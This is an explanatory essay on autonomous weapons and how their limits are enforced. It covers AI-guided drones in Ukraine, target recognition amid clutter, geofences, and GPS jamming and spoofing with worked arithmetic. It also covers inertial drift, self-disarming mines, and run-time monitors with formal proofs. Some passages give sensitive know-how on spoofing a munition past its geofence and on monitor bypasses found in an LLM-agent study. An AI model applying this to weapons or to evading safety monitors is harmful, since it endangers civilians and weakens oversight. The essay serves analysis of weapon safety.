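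In most cases, an operator still chooses the target. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues found in *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026) that AI mostly did narrow jobs such as terminal guidance, while people kept control of lethal decisions. McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (September 2026) that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but plausibly could within a few years.

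There have been exceptions. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit's autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry in a test two years earlier. Both countries have since tested drones that select their own targets, Ukraine in Russian-occupied Crimea and Russia on a Ukrainian city.

### The drone that looked for propane tanks

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators had sent the drone to that station, and its software was to choose the exact target at the end of the flight. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to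 get around a nearby building and exploded there.

The evidence that nobody was steering the drones is fairly strong. The recovered drones had cameras but no antennas, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that a missing antenna proves little by itself, since a simple autopilot can also fly to stored coordinates without one. The code that investigators read, which listed the kinds of object to attack, is much stronger evidence. But these accounts all rely on the same New York Times report and on Ukrainian officials. Meduza adds that the wreckage in the newspaper's photographs came from drones other than the one that killed the three people.

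The drone's classification is less clear under the American definitions than in most headlines, which, like *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), called it fully autonomous. It was arguably semi-autonomous if the operators selected the station and the software only chose where to hit it, but autonomous if it would have dived on any propane tank it saw near the end of its route. The list of object types in the code makes the second reading more likely.

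Propane tanks are a narrow target class that a recogniser can probably learn well, because they are large and have a standard shape, but this protected no one. Petrol stations are normally civilian, so a drone that recognised every propane tank correctly would still hit the wrong things unless military use had made the station a lawful target. The class also restricted only what the drone aimed at, not what it might hit on the way. A crash into a building with people beside it does not count as a recognition error.

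According to DroneXL, local officials said the tests had concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and they did not know why Russia had chosen these. An expert told the newspaper that the developers had trained the weapon in simulation. The city's air defence commander believed the Russians were testing the system in the city to find and fix its mistakes.

### Empty skies and open water

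Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that the weapons are safe enough if they attack only objects, and only in places with little clutter, such as the open sea, the sky or the radio spectrum. The tank calculation supports this argument when applied to ships. If a stretch of ocean held three enemy warships and two merchant ships, a recogniser with the same error rates would direct 99 percent of its attacks at warships. Targets are also easier to recognise in these places, because ships at sea have little cover and few civilian objects fly like missiles.

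But clutter varies with place and time. If the same three warships were in a strait with 200 merchant ships, only 59 percent of attacks would be on warships. An enemy who knows this will sail close to the merchant ships. Airliners and friendly aircraft can also fill the sky over a war, and the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries shot some down by mistake.

Even in a nearly empty sea, a weapon can hit something it was not aimed at. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a British naval force. British warships launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that produce false radar echoes. The chaff diverted the missiles from the warships, but they flew on and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying military supplies, killing twelve people. The ship was a lawful target, but a hospital ship in the same position would have looked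 much the same on a simple radar seeker.

The best current case for autonomy in the air is defence against attack drones. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that Ukraine's defence minister announced an interceptor had automated 95 percent of an engagement, from launch to the destruction of a Russian Shahed. That figure is the share of the work the machine did, not a success rate, and one interception is weak evidence of reliability. Still, the task suits a weapon limited to a narrow target class, because a Shahed has a distinctive shape, flies slowly and carries nobody, and Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022. Much of the safety comes from that closure, so the same interceptor near a working airport would need a far better recogniser, or a person to approve each attack.

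Radars are the most doubtful of the three examples. Few things emit signals like those of an air defence radar, but an airport's radar may, and the munition cannot detect what is around the transmitter. The argument therefore holds where someone has checked that the area is empty and that no civilian object shares the target's signature, but not for the sea, the air or radars in general.

### Ground combat

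In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work in low-clutter settings but argues that ground combat is fundamentally different. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. He was twenty hours into a firefight when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

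He contrasts the sky with a street full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and civilians, where the enemy hides. A child crouching by the road may be playing, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge such scenes by inferring what people intend, whereas software compares patterns of pixels. He does not think more data or computing power will enable software to make that judgment.

His own story is partly evidence against his view that people should decide. An experienced officer with elite troops and air support made the wrong decision when every source agreed, and he concedes that software which flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. To support his view, he would need to show that people make fewer or less serious mistakes than machines in the same conditions, but nobody has good figures for either.

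His examples also apply to some weapons more than others. The child by the road is a serious problem for a weapon that attacks people, because its target class depends on intent. A weapon that attacks only tanks has to recognise tanks, which more data can improve, and does not have to interpret the child's behaviour.

Even so, Ramos is probably right about ground targets, for reasons that also apply to tanks. Civilian vehicles outnumber targets, so even a small error rate produces many wrong attacks. Burned-out tanks act as unintended decoys. People shelter beside vehicles, so a weapon may kill them even when it recognises the vehicle correctly.

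Camera images also leave out many of the facts that decide whether an attack is lawful. Better cameras will not show that a crew has arranged its surrender by radio, or that friendly troops captured a tank an hour ago. Headquarters could send the weapon this information, but militaries want autonomous weapons most where jamming makes the link unreliable, and a drone that has lost its link will treat the captured tank as an enemy one.

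## Limits on place and time

A planner who doubts that a weapon can tell tanks from lorries may be able to use a geofence to keep it away from lorries. A geofence is only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its own position. Most weapons now get their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can disrupt. A time limit is much harder to attack because it needs only a clock.

### How a geofence works

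Before launch, the planner stores the boundary as a list of corners, each with a latitude and a longitude. In flight, the onboard computer repeatedly estimates the weapon's position, checks whether it is inside the boundary and measures the distance to the nearest edge. The software blocks any attack if the estimated position is outside the boundary or closer to the edge than a safety margin.

Most published engineering work on such limits concerns civilian drones. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes keep-in fences, which hold a drone inside a boundary, from keep-out fences, which hold it outside one. A munition might need both, for example a 20-kilometre box with a circle around an airport cut out of it.

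The safety margin has to cover the distance the aircraft travels before it can react. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) calculates this distance by multiplying speed by reaction time. At 250 knots (128.6 metres per second), a reaction time of 20 seconds gives a margin of 2,572 metres. An example program in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) instead calculates the time to reach each side of the fence, by dividing the distance to that side by the aircraft's speed. It gets the aircraft's position and speed from GPS.

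The margin also has to cover errors in the position estimate. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), a paper on keeping aircraft apart, adds a fixed buffer for these errors. Engineers choose a bound that the error has only a small probability of exceeding, then widen the separation to allow for it. The paper's proof holds only for errors within the bound. This is enough for ordinary receiver errors, which engineers can measure, but not for spoofing.

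A munition must also check where its target is, because it could be well inside the fence and still dive on something outside. This is difficult for an anti-radar munition if its seeker measures the direction of a signal but not the distance. Suppose it is flying 3,000 metres above flat ground and detects a radar 10 degrees below the horizontal. The radar is then about 17 kilometres away (3,000/tan 10°). If the true angle is 9 degrees, the distance is 18.9 kilometres, so an error of one degree can misplace the radar by almost 2 kilometres. The munition can reduce the error by taking bearings from several points or by waiting until it is closer.

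Designers also have to decide what happens when an aircraft breaches its fence. The civilian drone in *DesCert* (2022) has five seconds to get back within its margin. If it fails, it lands, reports its location and ends the mission. Landing is a poor option for a munition because it leaves a warhead on the ground where someone could find it.

An aircraft can cross its geofence even when nobody is attacking the system. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a reconnaissance flight in which the aircraft briefly crossed its fence several times. One possible reason is a flawed position estimate. Reflected signals or too few satellites in range can shift the estimate, which sends the aircraft off course.

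### Jamming and spoofing satellite signals

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, each roughly 20,000 kilometres away. The signals are so weak when they arrive that a jammer on the ground can drown them out with modest power. A heavily jammed receiver usually stops producing a position. The weapon's software can detect this and switch to its fallback action.

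Spoofing is worse because it may leave nothing to detect. The spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals slightly stronger than the real ones, and the receiver calculates a normal-looking position from them. Suppose a munition is circling 5 kilometres inside the eastern edge of its box, and a spoofer gradually moves its apparent position 8 kilometres to the west. The autopilot compensates by steering east, which takes the munition 3 kilometres outside the box. Its computer still places it 5 kilometres inside, so the fence permits an attack.

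Researchers at the University of Texas showed that false GPS signals can mislead a real aircraft. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes how a radio signal from half a mile away made a drone's receiver register a climb, and the drone descended to correct it. The university announced the result as the first of its kind in *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). The drone relied on civilian GPS signals, which others can imitate because their format is public. Armed forces also have encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge, but an enemy can still jam them, or record them and rebroadcast them with a delay.

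An enemy defending its radars will often prefer to spoof the munition into placing itself outside the fence. The munition then will not attack, which protects everything inside the fence. Something similar seems to have happened in Moscow in 2016, when satellite receivers near the Kremlin began to show positions at Vnukovo airport, almost 30 kilometres away. The likely purpose was to trigger the airport keep-out fences built into many commercial drones. This kind of spoofing deprives the attacker of a target but harms no bystander. However, a commander who loses enough munitions this way may be tempted to switch the fence off.

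Jamming also reaches further at height. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, from the Finnish communications agency Traficom, explains that interference weakens rapidly near the ground because of terrain, vegetation and buildings. Over open sea, a drone at 100 metres has a line of sight to transmitters at sea level up to about 40 kilometres away, and this rises to about 130 kilometres at 1,000 metres. More jammers can therefore reach a munition that circles high to search than one that stays low.

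As a partial defence, *RTLola* suggests comparing the speed from GPS with the speed calculated from an accelerometer, which measures changes in motion. A large difference suggests that something is wrong. This check catches a sudden jump, but a patient spoofer can keep the shift small enough to pass for the accelerometer's own error, which grows quickly.

### Navigating without satellites

A weapon that has lost satellite navigation can fall back on inertial navigation. Its computer adds up accelerometer readings to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. This uses no outside signals, so an enemy cannot jam it, but small errors accumulate.

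Suppose an accelerometer has a constant error *b*. After a time *t*, the calculated velocity is wrong by *bt*, and the position is wrong by

½*bt*².

The error grows with the square of the flight time. If *b* is one thousandth of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, the error is about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

Gyroscopes, which measure how the weapon is tilted, can add a larger error. The computer uses the tilt to separate gravity from the weapon's acceleration. If a gyroscope drifts at a constant rate *r*, in radians per second, the computer counts a growing share of gravity as horizontal acceleration, and the position error is *grt*³/6. Some drones instead estimate their movement from an airspeed sensor and a compass, so wind carries them off course unless they correct for it.

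| Source of error | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer error of a thousandth of *g* | 18 m | 1.8 km |
| Gyroscope drift of 10 degrees an hour | 17 m | 17 km |
| Wind of 5 metres per second that the drone ignores | 300 m | 3 km |

Better instruments drift far less. An airliner's inertial navigation system is typically off by only a kilometre or two after an hour, but it costs more than many drones.

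A fixed safety margin is therefore unsafe once satellite navigation is lost. The margin has to grow with the time since the last reliable position. For the munition with the 20-kilometre box, accelerometer error alone requires a margin of 1.8 kilometres on every side after ten minutes, which leaves about two-thirds of the original area. By the same formula, the margin reaches 10 kilometres after 24 minutes, which leaves no usable area. (A more exact calculation, which allows for the curvature of the Earth, gives 29 minutes.) From then on, no estimated position can guarantee that the munition is inside the box, though its permission may last another hour and a half.

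Alternatively, a weapon can update its position by recognizing the ground below it. Cruise missiles have done this since the Cold War by measuring the height of the terrain with radar and comparing it with a stored map. Some newer drones compare camera pictures with stored satellite images. A good match removes the accumulated position error, and jamming satellite signals does not affect either method.

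Both methods need ground with distinctive features. Water and flat desert have almost none, so in 1991 American planners reportedly sent some Tomahawk missiles to Iraq over the mountains of Iran. Snow, darkness and smoke can hide the features a camera needs, and months of shelling can change them. A wrong match is worse than no match because the computer then shrinks its safety margin around the wrong place.

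### Drones that strayed across borders

In 2026, Ukraine sent thousands of long-range drones against Russian ports and other targets near the Gulf of Finland. Some came down in NATO countries instead.

The best-documented cases are four drones found in Finland in March and April. In September, Finnish police and border guards concluded that strong jamming of satellite navigation (GNSS) over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, according to Lehto (2026), in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. Ukraine had not aimed them at Finland. Each carried a few kilograms of explosives, according to the Finnish magazine Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). One exploded when it hit trees, and the authorities blew up the other three.

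Jamming and wind together could plausibly take a drone far off course. If jamming forces the drone to navigate by compass and airspeed, a crosswind of 5 metres per second carries it 36 kilometres sideways in two hours, and over open sea there are no landmarks to correct the error. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding of the inquiry.

The causes elsewhere are less certain. On 23 and 25 March, Ukrainian drones crashed in all three Baltic states, one of them into a power station chimney in Estonia. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), the Warsaw research institute OSW judged the likely cause to be Russian electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. Ukraine apologised and blamed electronic warfare "in some cases", according to European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises for drones entering Baltic states' airspace* (2026). CBS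 News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* (2026) reported that Latvia's military shot down a drone in June and also blamed electronic warfare. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reported that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace one night in November.

Ukraine's foreign minister claimed in March, citing intelligence, that Russia diverts Ukrainian drones on purpose, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). He repeated the claim after two drones damaged four empty tanks at a Latvian fuel depot on 7 May. Latvia's defence minister lost his job over the incident. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called the foreign minister's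 statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses this tactic. But Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia, and Finland's inquiry attributed its four cases to jamming and weather. Steering a drone into a particular country would require spoofing, whereas jamming only makes it lose its way. Russia may have done both at different times.

A drone's track is rarely enough to establish why it flew where it did. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that on 1 September a drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva, then turned back towards Russia before reaching the border. A spoofer, the wind or a mistake in its programmed route could each have caused the flight towards Narva.

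The most useful count comes from Estonia's defence minister in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He reports 39 entries, with six drones coming down on Estonian territory, while Ukraine used thousands of drones against nearby targets in Russia. He lists human and technical errors in setting routes, and Russian air defences, as possible causes. If "thousands" means 4,000, about one drone in a hundred entered Estonia. All 39 entries happened on 12 days. They cluster partly because Ukraine launches drones in large raids, but jamming could also contribute, since a jammer affects every vulnerable drone within its range.

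*At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026) gives a wider tally, starting in 2025, that counts Ukrainian drones together with Russian ones and others from Belarusian territory. The tally therefore shows how common incursions have become, but not how often jamming causes them.

None of these incidents is known to have involved a weapon that chose a target in the wrong country. A drone that flies to stored coordinates and dives does not choose a target. If its position estimate is 50 kilometres off, it hits whatever is 50 kilometres from the target its operators chose. The Latvian fuel depot is the most ambiguous case, because Ukraine often attacks oil facilities, and software trained to recognise storage tanks could have picked out the ones there. There is no public evidence that it did. The location of the damage is not enough to show whether it did,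 but the drone's software or camera recordings might be.

An autonomous weapon that strays could do more damage than a stray drone that does not search for targets. Several of the drones that came down in Estonia fell in a lake or near small villages. A weapon that was still searching would have flown past the lake until it found something that matched its target class.

### The Jag Vivek

A weapon can also pick the wrong target without straying. On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 on an exercise off Hawaii fired a Harpoon, an anti-ship missile that finds its target with its own radar, at an empty target ship. The missile, which carried no explosive, instead hit the Indian merchant ship Jag Vivek and killed a crewman. The Navy said the merchant ship was close enough to the missile's path for the radar seeker "to guide on it instead of the original target" (Deseret News, *Navy missile accidentally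 hits Indian merchant ship killing 1*, 1988).

After a missile hit a freighter during a Navy exercise, the Navy and the ship's captain disagreed about why the ship was there. In the Los Angeles Times article *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), a Navy spokesman said the ship was in restricted waters, that the Navy had given four days' notice of the exercise, and that crews normally survey the area thoroughly before firing. The captain said he was following a course the missile range had given him, and that 40 minutes before the missile struck, the range had told him he was clear of the danger area. The article appeared two days after the accident, while the Navy was still investigating.

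The spokesman gave the missile's speed as 684 miles per hour and its nominal range as 65 miles, so it can't have flown for much more than six minutes. The ship would not have moved far in that time, so the Navy probably had wrong information about the area before the launch. If the captain's account is correct and the ship was travelling at 15 knots, it had covered about 18 kilometres since range staff told him he was clear. The F/A-18 fired from beyond visual range of both ships, so its pilot could not have seen the mistake.

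A geofence around the missile range would not have prevented the accident, because the missile and both ships were inside it. The boundary was safe only if no other ships were inside it, and the missile could not check for them.

### Limits that need only a clock

A time limit is much easier to enforce than a limit on place. A cheap quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts in a million is off by about a seventh of a second after two hours and by less than a minute after 30 days. An enemy also has no outside signal to jam, unless the weapon gets its time from navigation satellites. In that case a spoofer could turn the clock back and keep the weapon armed past its deadline. Designers can prevent this by setting the clock at launch and having it ignore later corrections.

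When the time limit expires, a munition in the air has to come down somewhere. If it is supposed to fly home or dive into an empty field, it has to determine its position, so jamming can still interfere. Disarming the warhead doesn't require a position, but the munition may fall on someone. Fuel provides a backup limit, though a munition that can fly for nine hours may not run out until seven hours after its time limit.

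A time limit does not change when circumstances do. If a ceasefire starts after one hour, a munition with a two-hour limit stays dangerous for another hour unless someone can call it off. An enemy who knows the limit can switch off their radars until it expires. This may still suit the attacker, because its aircraft can fly past while the radars are off.

### Mines that disarm themselves

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) allows no more than 10 percent of scattered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. These limits depend on both self-destruction, in which a mechanism destroys the mine, and self-deactivation, in which the mine becomes inoperable because a component such as its battery is irreversibly exhausted. If one mine in ten fails to destroy itself and the two mechanisms fail independently,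 deactivation must work on 99 of every 100 remaining mines to reach one in a thousand. A battery suits this purpose well because, if it dies early, this common-cause failure may stop the self-destruct timer but also makes the mine safer by preventing it from firing.

The figures apply only to some mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and no failure rate applies to them. Armies may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that lack these features if they fence, mark and monitor the area, and clear the mines before leaving. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines.

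Both limits apply only to activated mines, and only those that still work as mines count against the 120-day limit. A mine that never armed therefore counts against neither limit, and one with a dead battery does not count against the 120-day limit. Mines of both kinds still contain explosive, so a clearance team has to treat them as dangerous.

Observed failure rates look much higher than claimed rates. The United States reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. *Lessons learned using landmines in war with Iraq*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, says the reported failure rate was 0.01 percent, while other government studies found rates of 7 percent and more than 10 percent for artillery-scattered mines.

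| Failure rate | Failures among 118,000 mines |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (reported) | 12 |
| 0.1% (the protocol's limit after 120 days) | 118 |
| 7% (lower rate in other studies) | 8,260 |
| 10% (the protocol's limit after 30 days) | 11,800 |

The protocol's two rows are only for comparison, because the protocol did not exist in 1991 and its limits would not have covered the anti-vehicle mines.

The number of mines that failed in the Gulf is disputed. POGO, citing GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, reports that the failure rate was higher than expected. GAO's own report, *Military Operations* (2002), describes the effect of using these mines in the war as unknown. The Department of Defense objected in its *Reply by DoD to GAO report* (2004) that a draft had confused mines with other unexploded munitions and so implied too high a failure rate.

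The objection is fair if the question is whether the timers worked. Some of the difference between 0.01 and 10 percent may also come from mines that never armed, which one study might count as failures and another might leave out. But people clearing the ground have to deal with every unexploded object, whatever the reason it failed.

Cluster bomblets allow a clearer comparison. Israel's M85 bomblet has a self-destruct fuse, and tests had suggested that about 1 percent would fail. In 2007, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites in southern Lebanon and estimated that about 10 percent had failed. A fuse that works on a hard, level test range may not work after the bomblet lands in soft soil or catches in a tree. The hardware that must act when time runs out is probably a bigger problem for time limits in general than the clock.

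### Keeping the commander's information current

A small area and a short time also limit how much can change after the commander last checked. Suppose reconnaissance has just shown that a square area contains no civilian vehicles, and that on average one vehicle enters every ten hours for each kilometre of boundary. If the square is 20 kilometres wide, it has 80 kilometres of boundary, so about 16 vehicles will enter in two hours. If it is 2 kilometres wide and the time limit is ten minutes, the expected number is 0.13, so the chance that any vehicle will enter is about one in eight.

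Real traffic follows roads, which helps the commander with the smaller box even more. A single drone might be able to watch the one or two roads into the smaller box, but not every road into a box 20 kilometres wide.

However, a small box leaves little room for navigation errors. With the accelerometer from the earlier example, the margin needed without satellite navigation reaches 1 kilometre after about seven and a half minutes, which leaves no usable area in the 2-kilometre box. A limit of three minutes would keep the error to about 160 metres. A small box therefore also needs a short time limit where jamming is likely.

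Such tight limits require someone to find the target shortly before the attack and launch the weapon from nearby, whereas a munition that searches for nine hours is useful because it can find the target itself. Tight limits suit an attack on a battery that a reconnaissance drone has just photographed, but they are much less useful against a radar that transmits for two minutes a day from an unknown place. A commander hunting for such a radar has to accept older information or give up the target.

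## Building limits into software and hardware

A box on a map or a two-hour time limit only works if some part of the weapon blocks attacks outside it. The software that flies a drone and finds its targets is large, changes often and may include a neural network, so engineers can't check all of it. Instead, they usually put a run-time monitor, which is small enough to check thoroughly, between that software and the parts of the weapon that can do harm.

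### A complex controller and a simple one

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes the standard design, called Simplex. A primary controller, which engineers may not have fully verified, flies the aircraft. When a monitor detects that the aircraft is about to breach a limit, a switch hands control to a backup controller that does something simple and safe. Engineers concentrate on verifying the monitor, the switch and the backup.

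*Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller for best performance and a backup based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. A backup can also be much cruder, as in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where a six-rotor drone turns off its motors and opens a parachute.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent the breach. Suppose a drone flies straight at its geofence at 50 metres per second, and the backup turns it away in a 30-degree bank. The radius of the turn is

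*v*²/(*g* tan *φ*),

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. This gives about 440 metres, which is how much closer the drone gets to the fence before it flies parallel to it. A monitor that waits until the fence is 300 metres away has waited too long. At twice the speed, the turn needs four times the distance.

Engineers usually have to prove beforehand that the backup works from every situation where the monitor might switch to it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks in flight can replace this advance proof. Before accepting a new command, their monitor checks that the aircraft would still have a safe way out afterwards. If not, the aircraft follows the last escape plan that passed the check. In their simulations, neural networks flying groups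 of F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

Stopping an attack is often easier than correcting a flight path, because a bomb can stay on its rack but an aircraft has to keep flying somewhere. A munition already in its final dive is harder to make safe, because it will hit something even if the monitor disarms the warhead.

### One attack, step by step

Consider a drone with four small bombs that home in on radars. It may attack radars on a stored list, inside a 20-kilometre box, for two hours. The planner has also limited it to two attacks, and only while it is in contact with an operator. After 70 minutes, the main computer proposes to bomb a radar. With invented numbers, the monitor's checks might run as follows:

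1. *Position.* The radar appears to be 900 metres inside the boundary. The monitor allows for an error of 450 metres in that estimate and for the bomb to miss by 50 metres. The total is less than 900, so the attack passes.
2. *Clock.* The bomb takes 40 seconds to fall, so it will land well before the deadline.
3. *Link.* The operator's last message arrived 12 seconds ago with a valid authentication code, and it was not an order to stop.
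4. *Target class.* The radar's frequency and pulse pattern match an entry in the library.
5. *Number of attacks.* The drone has attacked once, so it has one attack left. The monitor records the second attack in permanent memory *before* the release. A power failure at the wrong moment then costs the drone an attack instead of giving it an extra one.
6. *Release.* The monitor closes a switch in the release circuit for half a second. The main computer has to send its own signal in that time, so neither can drop a bomb alone.

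If any check fails, the switch stays open. The next section covers the fallback action, which is what the drone should do if it has no usable position or link.

The monitor cannot enforce a limit if the main computer can reach the release mechanism another way. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found this kind of gap in simulations of planning software for medical evacuation and military supply (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026). Their monitor also checked sequences of actions, because several permitted steps can add up to a forbidden one, as when an aircraft receives a protective medical marking and later takes on ammunition. In 400 randomised scenarios for each task, the monitor stopped every violation and blocked nothing legitimate, and each check took microseconds. But in other experiments, three functions produced a restricted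 result without passing the relevant check, and a forged authorisation satisfied one of the rules. The software was not controlling weapons, but a weapon's monitor could have the same two weaknesses.

### What a proof adds

A formal proof of the position check covers every combination of fence corner and heading, while a million test runs could miss the one combination on which the check fails. Engineers write an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, then prove, usually with the help of other software, that the program always does it.

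For the drone's position check, the statement could be that the bomb never lands outside the boundary if the radar's true position is within *e* metres of the estimate and the bomb lands within *d* metres of the radar. To guarantee this, the monitor permits a release only when the estimate is inside the boundary and at least *e* + *d* metres from its edge. If both conditions hold, the bomb lands no further than *e* + *d* metres from the estimate, and every point that close is inside the boundary. In the example, *e* is 450 and *d* is 50.

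This proof, like the aircraft-separation proof in the previous section, no longer applies once a spoofer makes the error larger than *e*. If the proof is sound and the hardware works, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most the chance that one of the assumptions fails, and an enemy can raise that chance. The proof rules out mistakes in the program's logic, but it does not make the navigation harder to spoof.

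Designers can make *e* change during flight. The geofence program in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* takes the satellite receiver's accuracy estimates as inputs. A designer could use these estimates to widen the margin when reception is poor. This would not help much against a spoofer, because a receiver tracking strong false signals may report excellent accuracy.

A proof also takes the stored boundary as given. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* warns that a fence smaller than the site it protects may let a drone into restricted airspace. If a planner draws the circle around an airport too small, the proof that the monitor enforces that circle still holds, even though the circle is wrong.

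### Which limits can engineers prove?

| Limit | What engineers can prove | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No release after the deadline | The clock is accurate enough |
| Number of attacks | No more than two releases | The memory keeps the count |
| Area | No bomb lands outside the boundary | The errors stay within their stated bounds |
| Supervision | No release without a recent, valid message | The operator is paying attention and understands the situation |
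| Radar signature | No release unless the signal matches the library | Only legitimate targets in the area send such signals |
| Target class from pictures | No release unless the classifier's score is above the threshold | The classifier is right |

Proofs work best for limits on time and number of attacks, because their assumptions concern simple parts that engineers can test and an enemy can hardly reach. They also work for limits on area, as long as the weapon's navigation is reliable. For limits on target type, in the last row, a proof has to assume that the classifier identifies objects correctly, which is almost the whole problem. A monitor can check that the classifier gave an object a score of 0.9 for "tank", but it can't check that the object is a tank.

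Nobody has an exact statement of what to prove about software that recognises targets, so more powerful proof software would not solve the problem. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised the question of how to specify a program that distinguishes people from other objects. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI systems, calls writing such a specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A limit on location can be stated exactly, because a point on a map is either inside a polygon or outside it, but a tank in a picture is a pattern in perhaps a million numbers, and nobody can list which patterns count as a tank.

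Defining a tank by its parts leaves the problem of defining the parts. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) makes this argument about pedestrians. A rule could define a pedestrian as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head, but then someone has to define a leg in terms of pixels. Turrets and tracks pose the same difficulty. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that checking whether a program found every pedestrian in a picture requires knowing where the pedestrians are. A checker that could work this out without mistakes would already have solved the original problem.

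*CAMUS* suggests using a simulator, because the contents of each simulated image are known. Engineers could then try to prove that a classifier recognises every tank the simulator can produce. The proof would hold for simulated tanks, but a real tank under a sheet-metal shed might not resemble anything the simulator produces. Engineers can also sometimes prove that small changes to a particular image will not change the classifier's output. This does not show that the output is correct, since a classifier could consistently mislabel a harvester as a tank despite such changes.

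A weaker guarantee may be more realistic. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes contracts that require a system to have at least a stated probability of complying. A classifier could meet such a contract, but the probability has to be estimated from trials and holds only in conditions similar to those trials.

### Geofences that have flown

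NASA built Safeguard, one of the best-documented independent geofences. Dill, Young and Hayhurst write in *SAFEGUARD* that it works separately from a drone's autopilot and enforces rules that people set before the flight, such as areas to stay inside or outside and limits on speed and altitude.

According to Tech Briefs, a technology magazine, Safeguard's formal verification guarantees that it detects possible boundary violations. The guarantee does not cover stopping the drone. NASA (2020) reported flight tests in which a simple companion device used Safeguard's signal to end the flights of two drones so that the team could learn how they fell. A drone that loses power 100 metres up while flying at 15 metres per second can travel another 68 metres horizontally before it lands, ignoring air resistance. If the margin does not allow for this distance, the drone can land outside the boundary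 even if the monitor detects the boundary perfectly.

Ancel (2024) describes later NASA tests in which small drones also assessed risk during flight and carried out contingency plans, either automatically or through a pilot. These tests support the basic design, which pairs an unverified autopilot with a separate monitor. They don't show how the design would perform if an enemy falsified the position data.

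### Ground-collision avoidance

The strongest operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is designed to keep fighter pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts at the last moment and works even if the pilot is unconscious, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

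Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably at an earlier date, and says the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. The saves are evidence that a monitor can take over a fast aircraft in service, in situations nobody staged. However, calculating the failure rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and did not.

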